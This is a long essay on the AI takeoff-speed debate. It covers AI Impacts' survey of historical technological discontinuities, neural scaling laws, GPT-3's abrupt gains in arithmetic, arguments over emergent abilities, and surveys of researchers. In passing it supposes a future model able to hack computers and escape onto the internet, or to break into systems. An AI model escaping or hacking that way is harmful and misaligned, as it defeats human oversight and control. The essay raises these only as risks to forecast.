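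In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) pointed out that Yudkowsky's analogy between self-improving AI and a chain reaction concerns the moment when a pile of uranium goes from nearly inert to extremely reactive, not the jump in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons. That jump seems to have come mainly from nuclear reactions releasing far more energy than chemical ones. Nuclear weapons therefore show that a newly discovered physical effect can put a technology thousands of years ahead of its trend, but they provide little evidence about feedback loops.

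The *Great Eastern* is a much weaker case. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built it about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. Measured against an exponential trend in their size, the ship was about 400 years early. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it becomes vertical at a definite date, here the late 1860s. Measured against the hyperbola, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early, and more than a dozen smaller discontinuities in warship size disappear.

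The ship was also a commercial failure. It never filled its holds and lost money for years. By many measures, nobody built a larger one for forty years. Ship size was evidently a poor guide to what shipowners wanted.

Hyperbolas matter here because some gradualists, including Christiano, describe the history of economic growth as a long acceleration. Growth that follows a hyperbola can become explosive without departing from its trend. Finding "no discontinuity" from such a trend therefore shows only that someone could have drawn the right curve in advance. In the case of ships, the explosion that the curve predicted never came.

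The size of the jump from the first transatlantic telegraph depended even more on the measure. The telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. For a 140-character message, the jump equaled more than two thousand years of progress at the previous rate, but a letter of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic shows how steady progress can produce a sudden result. Airplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not set a record for the fastest crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. If the Wright brothers' airplane had had that range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Instead, sixteen years of progress in airplanes showed up in the record all at once. Yudkowsky's example of the almost complete self-driving car involves the same kind of threshold. In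 the case of long-range missiles, Grace thought that anyone comparing the trends for rockets and airplanes could plausibly have predicted the jump.

The finished study gives some support to AI Impacts' 2018 argument that progress should be smoother on measures people care about. Sixteen of the trends tracked features of products, such as the size of a ship, and eleven of these had a large discontinuity. Six tracked something close to the product's main purpose, and none of these had one. Six trends picked at random from the 38 would all lack a large discontinuity only about 4 percent of the time. But these numbers are small, the researchers sorted the trends by judgment, and some trends cover far more years than others.

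### Chess programs and AlexNet

Only two of the areas involved AI. In *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts looked at the best program on a Swedish rating list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no discontinuity of ten years or more. The trend was regular enough that a jump equal to four years of progress stands out in 2008. That jump occurred partly because the testers had moved to faster computers just as an unusually strong program, Rybka 3, appeared.

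AlexNet is the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. Many people date the rise of deep learning from that victory. The best error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 percent in 2011, then to 16.4 percent with AlexNet. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AlexNet's result was a discontinuity of 3 years in the error rate itself, 4 years in its logarithm and 6 years in its reciprocal.

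These results are weak evidence of continuity. The contest had run only twice before, which is too few results to establish a trend. The error rate also could not have shown a ten-year discontinuity. It had been falling by 2.4 points a year, so a ten-year discontinuity would have required eleven years of progress at once, or 26.4 points, and only 25.8 points remained before it reached zero.

The 38 trends leave out Go, the most obvious AI candidate for a discontinuity. In its list of suggested research projects, which the forecaster Nuño Sempere quotes in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts names recent Go programs as a particularly important case to check. Christiano himself estimates that AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of its trend, which would put it at the threshold for a substantial discontinuity. If Go had been included, one of three AI areas might have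 shown a discontinuity, instead of none of two.

### How far the count applies to AI

The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of sudden jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering rewards and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, and they never finished examining about fifty of them. Because they were looking for jumps, the 32 percent is closer to an upper limit for ordinary technologies than to an average. They could also have missed jumps in some trends, since they examined only part of those trends' history.

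Four of the ten events concern how fast something crosses the Atlantic, so the list is less varied than it looks. It might have been much shorter if the researchers had chosen a different ocean or left out ocean crossings. Data quality seems to be a smaller problem. Grace expected many errors in the details but would have been surprised if the list gained or lost more than three entries.

Another difficulty is that AI has no single trend. Suppose that a sudden lead in any one of 20 abilities, such as hacking or persuasion, would upset the balance of power, and that each ability has an independent 1 percent chance of a large jump in a given decade. The chance of at least one jump is then about 18 percent. AI abilities tend to rise together, which would lower this figure, but the 1 percent for one trend still understates the risk that people in the takeoff debate care about.

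Critics also doubted that counting past technologies was the right method. One argued in a later discussion that anyone hoping to foresee nuclear weapons should have studied the energy in atomic nuclei, since no graph of earlier explosives could have revealed it. This resembles Yudkowsky's complaint in 2018 that Grace might be merely grouping AI with other technologies. The criticism is fair when someone has a physical theory of the new technology, but nobody has one for intelligence, and a rough base rate is a reasonable place to start without one.

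Another critic objected that a patient researcher can make almost anything look continuous by finding the right measure afterward. The critic thought it more important whether a development is sudden for the people who have to respond to it. Steady improvement in European ships, for example, would not have made the Europeans' arrival less sudden for the Aztecs. AI Impacts' procedure partly guards against the first problem, because the researchers usually chose measures on which they expected to find jumps. It does not address the second, which one of Alexander's readers also raised about AlphaGo.

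In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) see debates over whether AGI will transform society as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, more than as disagreements about the technology itself. The arguments over AI Impacts' count fit that description quite well. Both sides accept that nuclear weapons were a jump and that most inventions were not, but they disagree about which of those facts is a guide to AI.

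### Sempere's 50 technologies and Korzekwa's patterns

Sempere had already studied ship sizes and the time it took to sail around the world. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, he tried to avoid selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. After reading briefly about each one, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the discontinuities seemed "big", or 24 percent of the 50 technologies.

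Sempere guessed that a third of the big discontinuities would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would be 4 in 50 technologies, which he rounded up to 10 percent. Excluding printing, the big discontinuities came an average of 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later, so he used a rate of about 1 percent a year for technologies that have one. Multiplying 10 percent by 1 percent a year gives 0.1 percent a year, the same as AI Impacts' rate. The match is less impressive than it looks because it depends on his guess that a third would pass.

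AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's 50 technologies, which allowed a partial check on that guess. He had rated seven of the eight as plausibly big discontinuities, but AI Impacts had confirmed only three, all of them large and robust. AI Impacts thus confirmed fewer than half of the discontinuities that a well-informed reader had thought plausible, though eight cases are too few to estimate the proportion precisely.

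After working through the history in detail, Sempere raised his estimate of the chance that AI will see a large, robust discontinuity at some point to 30 percent, close to Christiano's one in three. He put the rate at 2 percent a year if there is to be one, which makes the overall chance about 5 or 6 percent over a decade. He said he had not reached these numbers in a principled way and might change them substantially after more thought.

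Rick Korzekwa, who had worked on the AI Impacts project, later wrote in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value and then improves very quickly. The first airplane to cross the Atlantic nonstop, for example, barely made it. He also wrote that lesser-known advances tend to come before the famous one. Korzekwa had not rigorously checked whether these patterns hold in general, and when a reader objected that he had drawn heavily on technologies from the discontinuity project, he agreed that this was basically right.

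The first of these patterns supports Christiano's premise that a worse version comes before a better one. But his argument also requires the worse version to have nearly as much effect, and a useless prototype that improves very quickly is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Nuclear weapons were again the exception, because the first ones were already devastating. Korzekwa attributed this to wartime secrecy, urgency and the scarcity of uranium and plutonium, which left little opportunity to build useless test versions first. He thought how the bomb was developed should make people more worried about AGI.

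### Sudden doublings in early economic growth

Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, in its general form, requires output to double over some period of 4n years before it first doubles in n years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), for which Daniel Kokotajlo was the contact, also searched the history of the world economy for times when the n-year doubling had come first.

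On two occasions, output seems to have doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when people took up farming, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. Records for this second case are sparse, but at the growth rate just before it, output would have taken about 45,000 years to double.

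The estimates are shaky, since for such early dates they mostly combine guesses about population with the assumption that output per person hardly changed. But they affect the argument, because Christiano had said he chose his threshold roughly so that a fast takeoff would "break any plausible quantitative historical precedent". When a participant in a later discussion pointed out the two cases, he replied that he thought he had been wrong. He suspected that better data would make the early accelerations look gentler, but accepted that a fast takeoff by his definition would still not look that crazy beside them. He then described a fast takeoff as probably like the agricultural revolution sped up ten thousand times.

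In 2014, long-run economic growth was one of Christiano's main reasons for expecting gradual change. The closer look at that growth in 2020, two years after his essay, therefore weakened one of the historical arguments for a slow takeoff.

### What was known by February 2018

AI Impacts updated its pages as the work went on, so the finished versions do not show what earlier readers knew. But it left the wording of some older pages unchanged, and these give a fair idea of the evidence at several dates.

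AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) was published on 31 December 2014, the same day as the first version of the nuclear weapons study. Nine days later, Grace said the collection contained a couple of really big jumps, a couple of smaller ones and a much longer list of cases that were uncertain or unexamined. The main page followed on 2 February 2015.

In August 2015, Grace announced cash rewards for more examples of sudden technological progress. AI Impacts (2015) offered between $50 and $500 for each good example and listed two it already had, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, along with a moderate one. Hsu publicized the offer in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, an article for *Discover* magazine. The offer closed in November 2016. When AI Impacts last updated the page, on 28 September 2017, it still listed two good examples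 and a moderate one, but it also mentioned a large backlog of entries to check.

In its page on AGI, published in February 2018, AI Impacts reports "around five" verified discontinuities of more than ten years and several other likely cases. That number must predate the page's 2020 revision, because the researchers had counted 63 events by then.

| Date | Confirmed jumps | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
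| January 2015 | A couple of very large ones and a couple of smaller ones | Most of the suggested cases |
| September 2017 | Two good examples and one moderate one | A large backlog of suggestions |
| February 2018 | About five of more than ten years | Several likely cases, and any rate per trend or per year |
| April 2020 | Ten large and robust, five moderate and robust, 48 less clear | About fifty suggestions |

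Anyone who read the 2018 essays on publication could therefore have known that progress in nuclear weapons and superconductors had jumped and that AI Impacts had found only a few other cases, but not how often jumps happen, because AI Impacts had not published a count of the trends without them. It published its chess and AlexNet studies only on 7 February 2020, so the readers who reported changing their minds in 2018 and 2019 did so without either study. Tomasik and Christiano had published their gradualist views in 2014, before AI Impacts had released anything.

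People may have shared some of the evidence privately. On 24 February 2018, Grace wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that the evidence on this question "often seems to live in personal conversations". She also found the debate disappointing "in terms of anyone changing anyone else's mind", which suggests that what people had told each other by then had persuaded few of them.

At the time, she could have given her colleagues little more than an impression that there weren't many discontinuities to find. She had concluded this because suggested jumps often turned out not to be jumps and few promising new suggestions were coming in. By 2020 she thought she had read too much into this evidence. Better suggestions had arrived later, and the researchers had come across many discontinuities without particularly looking for them. The finished count led her to think that discontinuities were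 "more common than I thought previously", though still not that common.

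## What scaling laws and GPT-3 measured, and what follows for takeoff

AI Impacts' count of past jumps covers many ships and bridges but very little AI. Scaling laws are evidence about AI itself, and researchers were publishing such curves long before OpenAI did in 2020.

### Error curves before 2020

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how much the accuracy of neural networks improved with more training data. They tested six networks across translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. For each field, they shuffled a large data set and took samples of increasing size, starting at about 0.1 percent of the whole and doubling each time. They then looked for the network size that did best on each sample. The experiments used about 50 years of computing time on graphics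 chips.

In all four fields, the error followed a power law:

error ≈ α · m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a constant that depends on the problem, and β is a negative exponent. Theorists had mostly predicted a β of −0.5 or −1, but the measured values were between −0.07 and −0.35. For translation β was about −0.13, so a network with ten times the data still made about three quarters as many errors. The curve does not apply when there is so little data that a network can only guess, or so much that its error has reached the floor set by the randomness in the problem.

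Better network designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. This is relevant to Christiano's doubt about a "secret sauce", because such an insight could make the curve steeper or lower it a long way at once. The Baidu team saw only modest drops, but six networks were hardly enough to rule out a larger one.

Hestness and colleagues also list earlier results of the same kind. In 2001, Banko and Brill trained programs to choose between easily confused words, using up to a billion words of text, and the programs' errors seem to follow a power law. Amodei and colleagues reported a power law for speech recognition in 2016. But in 2017 another group concluded that accuracy in image classification rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, rather than as a power law. Hestness and colleagues thought the field had not yet settled whether power laws hold across most of deep learning, though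 people widely believed that more data and larger models would help. By December 2017, two months before the essays by Christiano and AI Impacts, anyone who followed this work could therefore have expected regular improvement.

### Kaplan's formula

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the best-known scaling-law study. They trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Parameters are the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its *loss* is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 10 percent chance would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it a 100 percent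 chance would have a loss of zero.

For a developer who has plenty of data and picks the best model size for the budget, the fitted formula is

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is the computing power spent on training and C₀ is a constant, about 310 million petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day.) Multiplying C by ten multiplies the loss by

10^(−0.050) ≈ 0.89

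so tenfold computing power lowers the loss by about 11 percent. These are the values that the formula gives for four budgets:

| Petaflop/s-days | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |

Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much computing power. Similar formulas relate loss to model size, with an exponent of 0.076, and to data, with an exponent of 0.095. The trend with computing power held over eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered. When Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent.

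Such a flat curve makes better algorithms very valuable. By this formula, a training method that lowered the loss by 10 percent would be worth about an eightfold increase in computing power. Smooth returns to computing power are therefore compatible with a sudden advance in algorithms. The law could hold perfectly for both the old method and the new one, and whoever found the new one could still jump ahead by the equivalent of several years of hardware spending.

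The formula also cannot hold forever, because it predicts a loss of almost zero for a large enough budget, and nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of the theory of deep learning, adds a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

It treats the law as a local fit to experiments and warns against reading it as a universal theorem, since the slope can differ between setups. This matters because takeoff lies well outside the range that anyone had measured in 2020.

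### What GPT-3 could do

In May 2020, Brown, Mann and colleagues announced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained eight models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, and found that the loss stayed close to the power law over another hundredfold increase in computing power. They then tested whether a lower loss makes a model more useful. In most tests, the prompt contained worked examples, typically 10 to 100, and the model had to continue the pattern without retraining. They call this the few-shot setting.

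Accuracy averaged over 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and it rose faster with a few examples in the prompt (few-shot) than with none. Brown and colleagues warn that this average is not a rigorous benchmark. It also obscures large differences between tasks. The table gives few-shot scores in percent for SuperGLUE (a standard set of language-understanding tests), trivia questions and addition.

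| Parameters | SuperGLUE | Trivia | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 50.2 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| 350 million | 56.2 | 16.3 | 4.1 | 0.45 |
| 760 million | 56.8 | 26.5 | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 billion | 60.0 | 32.1 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| 2.7 billion | 64.3 | 42.3 | 8.9 | 0.75 |
| 6.7 billion | 63.6 | 51.6 | 11.9 | 0.90 |
| 13 billion | 66.9 | 57.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 |
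| 175 billion | 73.2 | 71.2 | 100 | 80.4 |

SuperGLUE and trivia scores rise fairly steadily with model size. Accuracy on three-digit addition is below 1 percent for the six smallest models, then reaches 8 percent with the seventh and 80 percent with the eighth.

Part of that leap comes from the choice of model sizes. The largest model is more than 13 times the size of the next largest, while each of the others is at most about three times the size of the one before it. A model with 50 billion parameters might have scored in between. But the gap in model sizes cannot explain the jump in two-digit addition, where scores rose by 44 points between 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, slightly less than one doubling. By comparison, SuperGLUE scores rose by about 2 points per doubling over the whole range.

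GPT-3 had probably not memorized the sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. The model also made mistakes such as not carrying a 1, which suggests that it was calculating the answers.

A few other tasks showed the same pattern as addition. When the researchers put random punctuation between the letters of a word, the 13-billion-parameter model recovered the word 27 percent of the time and GPT-3 67 percent. On a set of reasoning questions written to fool language models, the smaller models did no better than guessing, and GPT-3 did slightly better than that on the last and hardest round. None of the eight models could spell words backward. Nobody could have predicted from the six smallest models' scores that three-digit addition was about to work and that reversing words was not.

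There are two fairly mundane explanations for the abruptness. The first is that an addition problem counts as correct only if the whole answer is right. If an answer takes five steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, its score is p^5. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3 to 17 to 59 percent, so the score can jump even when each step improves steadily. The second is that GPT-3 reads text in chunks averaging about 0.7 words, so it may receive a long number as one or two arbitrary symbols and have to learn which digits they stand for. One critic predicted that a model that saw the digits separately would improve more smoothly and need far fewer parameters. If so, the jump is better evidence of how OpenAI fed text to the model than of how intelligence grows.

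### Finnveden's extrapolation

Later in 2020, Lukas Finnveden tried to find out whether addition was typical. His essay *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* plots the scores of OpenAI's eight models against their loss rather than their size. All eight were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than efficient training of the small models required. The small models therefore did better for their size than they would have with efficient training, so plotting against size would have understated how much scaling helps.

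Finnveden rescaled every score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best achievable result, then averaged the scores within 11 categories. Most categories improved at surprisingly similar rates, and GPT-3 scored about as well as the smaller models' results suggested it would. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words and the questions designed to fool language models. OpenAI's average seemed to accelerate at the end largely because it included ten arithmetic tests, while a typical category had four or five. Much of the acceleration disappeared when each category counted equally.

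This is better evidence of smooth ability than the loss curve, because people had chosen the tasks for other reasons. But Finnveden himself points out a selection effect. Researchers keep using a benchmark when it is neither hopeless nor trivial for current models, so the benchmarks in use will tend to start and finish at similar scores. A task on which every model scores zero seldom becomes a popular benchmark, so the abilities most likely to appear suddenly are also the most likely to be missing from the benchmarks.

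*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* also projects the trends forward. Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least a thousandfold increase in computing power, which would have cost about $1 billion at the time. Finnveden thought an increase of 100,000 to a million times would more likely than not be enough, at $100 billion to $1 trillion before any savings from better hardware and software. He fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves because he could not tell from the data when the improvement would start to slow. He also extended Kaplan's formulas past roughly a trillion parameters, where they contradict each other because the formula for computing power predicts a lower loss than the formula for data allows.

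He expected that a model with near-perfect scores could automate tasks such as customer service and routine research assistance, but probably not most of the economy. None of the benchmarks tested long-term planning or original science, the abilities that matter most to the takeoff debate.

Finnveden concluded that he was now less likely to be "very surprised by scaling alone". He still allowed for sudden progress in algorithms and sudden increases in spending, and he called GPT-3 arguably an example of a sudden increase in spending. Language models had grown from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020, or tenfold roughly every nine months. GPT-3 was ten times larger and came about three months later, half a year ahead of that trend. A company willing to spend a hundred times more than its rivals could move much further along the same smooth curve at once.

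### The argument over emergent abilities

Participants in the discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* (2021) argued about which of these curves matters. One had charted the best scores on Penn Treebank, an old test of text prediction, and found that GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of the trend, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

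The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that this was a precise answer to the wrong question. A chart of loss can be used to predict how low the loss will be after another hundredfold increase in computing power, but not at what loss a model will be able to hack computers and escape onto the internet, or which ability will appear next. Gwern suspected that the loss curve looks smooth because it averages hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs.

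A model could plausibly learn arithmetic without a noticeable change in its overall loss curve. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0. The model has gone from hopeless to perfect at arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0005. By Kaplan's formula, increasing training compute from 100 to 1,000 petaflop/s-days lowers the loss by about 0.23, more than 400 times as much.

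Gwern's opponents in *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* expected most useful abilities to follow the loss fairly closely. They cited a Google chatbot whose answers became more sensible and specific, as judged by humans, almost linearly as its predictions improved. One of them also found it suspicious that the abilities that jump are always hard to measure, while the ones that improve smoothly are easy to measure. This complaint is reasonable for vague milestones but fails for addition, which is very easy to measure and still jumped. That participant conceded that arithmetic might be an exception, and expected exceptions to be hard to find.

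In 2022, Jason Wei and others popularized the name *emergent abilities* for skills that are absent in small models and present in large ones, and collected many more examples. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied that most of the abruptness came from all-or-nothing scoring. Giving partial credit for nearly right answers turned many of the jumps into gradual slopes.

Both groups had a point, and they were partly answering different questions. Partial-credit scoring can warn a developer that a skill is coming, if the developer has thought to test for it. But many real tasks succeed only if every step works. A program that gets nine of the ten steps for breaking into a computer system right still doesn't get in. The ability to break in would then arrive suddenly for the people it affects, even if the model had been improving smoothly at each step.

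By 2025, the case for predictability rested mainly on broad averages, such as the test scores that DeepMind's safety researchers cited in support of continuity. Finnveden found the same pattern with eight models in 2020. Such averages let a developer predict fairly well how capable the next model will be overall, but much less reliably whether it will acquire a particular dangerous skill.

### What smooth curves leave open

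Kaplan's formula has no variable for time. A tenfold increase in effective computing power lowers the loss by about 11 percent, whether developers add the computing power over five years or AI systems take over AI research and find ways to use the same hardware ten times as efficiently within a month. The speed of takeoff depends on how quickly the inputs grow. That depends on λ and β in the growth equation for AI software, and nobody can work out their values from a scaling law.

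People who believed in a sudden takeoff could therefore still expect smooth loss curves. In his written debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that some step in any process will always be continuous "on some level". He returned to his nuclear analogy, in which the number of new neutrons per neutron can rise very gradually from 0.999 to 1.001. Starting from a thousand neutrons, 10,000 generations at the lower value leave practically none, while the same number at the higher value produce about 22 million. A plot of new neutrons per neutron would still show a smooth line.

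Yudkowsky said this in September 2021, after the scaling laws appeared, but he had compared self-improving AI to a chain reaction in 2008, and that analogy already involved a quantity that rises smoothly past a threshold. This is some evidence that he did not adjust his theory to fit the scaling laws. The analogy gave no reason to expect a power law in the loss of language models, but it was consistent with one.

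Regular scaling fits one of his scenarios for a jump, in which somebody puts together the pieces of general intelligence and it "scales pretty well with added GPUs". The owner could then build a mind a hundred times larger by buying a hundred times as many chips, with no further insight, so reliable returns to computing power make the discovery more dangerous. By Kaplan's formula, a hundredfold increase in computing power lowers a language model's loss by about 21 percent, and the danger depends on what that reduction would allow an AI to do. *larger language models may disappoint you* lists as a separate assumption about scaling that a falling loss makes models smarter "fast enough to matter", and the scaling laws do not test this assumption.

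Smooth scaling helps Christiano's case in another way. He told Yudkowsky that models get better continuously with size, so whether there is a jump depends on whether someone builds the first version before or after it would be a very big deal. OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, had just come out, and he considered it a much better demonstration than anything before it but still not useful. If every ability first appears in a weak form and improves with each doubling of model size, the world will see powerful AI coming. GPT-3 supports this picture for language and programming, because it was impressive but too weak to do much harm, and larger models could be expected to improve on it.

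Christiano applied his 2018 argument, that a worse version comes first, to AI research. His conclusions do not follow from the scaling laws. He argued that at some point AI will double the speed at which people and AI together make progress. It might double it again six months later, and again three months after that. He thought AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, rather than only once it can double its abilities in ten seconds. Taken literally, this series ends in an explosion a year after the first doubling, much like the one he described in 2014. He thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds.

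### How far the results should have moved anyone

The likelihood ratios below, which are only illustrative, combine these considerations. Each row assumes that the events in the rows above it have already happened, so the ratios can be multiplied.

| Observation | Probability if takeoff will be slow | Probability if it will be fast | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss stays on its power law through GPT-3 | 90% | 75% | 1.20 |
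| Average benchmark scores rise without a break | 80% | 60% | 1.33 |
| A few skills appear abruptly | 50% | 70% | 0.71 |

The combined ratio is

1.20 × 1.33 × 0.71 ≈ 1.14

A researcher who starts with a 20 percent chance of slow takeoff therefore moves to 22 percent. Someone who read about the loss and the averages but not the arithmetic scores would use a likelihood ratio of 1.6 and move to 29 percent. Moving from 20 percent to Christiano's two-thirds requires a ratio of 8.

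The result is most sensitive to the 75 percent in the first row, which depends on why a person expected a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky's chain-reaction argument gives little reason to expect the loss to leave its trend before AI is doing AI research. But a researcher who expected deep learning to stall until somebody found a missing insight, which would then cause the jump, might have given only a 30 percent chance to the loss staying on trend through GPT-3. With that estimate, the first ratio becomes 3, the combined ratio becomes 2.9, and the researcher moves from 20 percent to 42 percent.

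The scaling results were therefore good evidence against one story about fast takeoff and weak evidence against the others. They could also lead people to expect AGI sooner, by suggesting that computing power is most of what AI needs. Garfinkel had described how people who expect AGI soon can come to expect a jump, because AI was still doing so little of the world's work.

### Who knew before publication

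Publication dates are a poor guide to when researchers saw the evidence if laboratory staff knew the results much earlier. For example, OpenAI's staff might have watched their models improve along smooth curves since 2016 or 2017.

Kaplan and colleagues trained on text that includes web pages people had linked to as late as October 2018, so their runs on the full data set happened at least eight months after Christiano published his essay on takeoff. OpenAI's staff may have noticed similar patterns in earlier work, but the fitted formula came from these later experiments.

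At least one senior person at OpenAI knew about such curves much earlier. Dario Amodei was first author of the 2016 speech recognition paper that the Baidu team cited, in which errors fell along a power law as the training data grew. He later guided OpenAI's scaling project throughout and co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. This is good evidence that people inside OpenAI were familiar with the idea before 2020. But the speech results were public, so they gave insiders no advantage over anyone who read the literature.

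OpenAI also relied on the scaling laws when it designed GPT-3. Brown and colleagues write that Kaplan's analysis led them to train much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. Their paper came out four months after his, and all ten people who wrote the scaling paper also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, so the team had probably been working from the results before January 2020.

The OpenAI researchers' private knowledge was mostly about loss. In the GPT-3 paper, they describe it as plausible that learning from examples in the prompt would also improve strongly with scale, and they trained the model partly to test this hypothesis. Gwern doubted that anyone at OpenAI could have said in 2015 that interesting behavior would start at around a billion parameters. That is an outsider's opinion, but it fits how the researchers described their own expectations.

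Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021, so he could have heard about internal results while writing his 2018 essay. He did not co-write either 2020 paper. He held his view before OpenAI was founded, but such results could have made his colleagues and friends more willing to agree with him.

However, knowing a result early does not make it stronger evidence. Suppose an OpenAI researcher in 2018 gave slow takeoff a 20 percent chance and then got an early look at the whole loss curve through GPT-3. With the illustrative ratio of 1.2, that researcher should have moved to 23 percent. Only someone who had expected deep learning to stall would have had reason to move much further, to about 43 percent.

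## How views moved after the scaling results

If the scaling results changed people's minds about takeoff, their stated views should have shifted after 2020. AI Impacts has the longest series of answers, having asked researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Most respondents worked on machine learning rather than AI safety, so they knew the technology well but had probably taken little part in the takeoff debate.

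### Three surveys of machine-learning researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences in May and June 2016 and got 352 responses. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) contacted about 4,271 such authors and got 738 responses, some of them partial. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) got 2,778 responses in autumn 2023 by adding four more venues. The response rate fell from 21 percent to 17 and then 15. Almost all the questions were identical in the three surveys, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

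The takeoff questions start from "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In two of them, respondents estimated the probability of an outcome two years and thirty years after HLMI. One outcome was that global technological improvement would "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)", and the other was that there would be machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". In the last question, respondents read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. They then chose one of five bands for the probability that the argument was broadly correct. Each question went to a random subset of respondents.

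| Median answer (number of respondents) | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| The same within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| The same within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |
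| Explosion argument broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |

Only one median changed, toward expecting more powerful AI after HLMI. The full distributions hardly changed either. In 2016, 29 percent of respondents put the explosion argument in one of the top two probability bands, compared with 33 percent in 2022 and 29 percent in 2023. The average probability, calculated from the midpoint of each band, rose from 43 percent in 2016 to 45 percent in 2022, which is well within sampling error.

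Machine-learning researchers did revise their forecasts of when HLMI would arrive. In 2016 their combined forecast gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2061, and in 2022 by 2060. By autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date had moved up to 2047. They evidently treated progress in language models as evidence about when HLMI would arrive, but not about how fast things would move afterward.

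With samples of this size, a change of less than about four points in the average would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the surveys would probably miss the effect that the scaling results should have had on most people. For example, a researcher who gave a fast takeoff a 43 percent chance and applied the illustrative likelihood ratio of 1.14 for the scaling results would lower that estimate to 40 percent. If most respondents had instead expected deep learning to stall, for which the ratio was 2.9, their estimates would have fallen to about 21 percent. The surveys are evidence against a shift that large, provided that respondents had takeoff in mind when they judged the explosion argument.

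The survey answers may not show whether researchers moved from Yudkowsky's view to Christiano's, because a respondent could have made that move without changing any answers. Explosive growth is part of Christiano's slow takeoff, so he could accept the explosion argument as readily as Yudkowsky. Most of a slow takeoff would be over by the time machines did every task better than people. Christiano expected only months between that point and a "singularity", so he would presumably have given high answers to the two-year questions. In Garfinkel's terms, the questions concern the explosive aftermath of AGI and not its sudden emergence.

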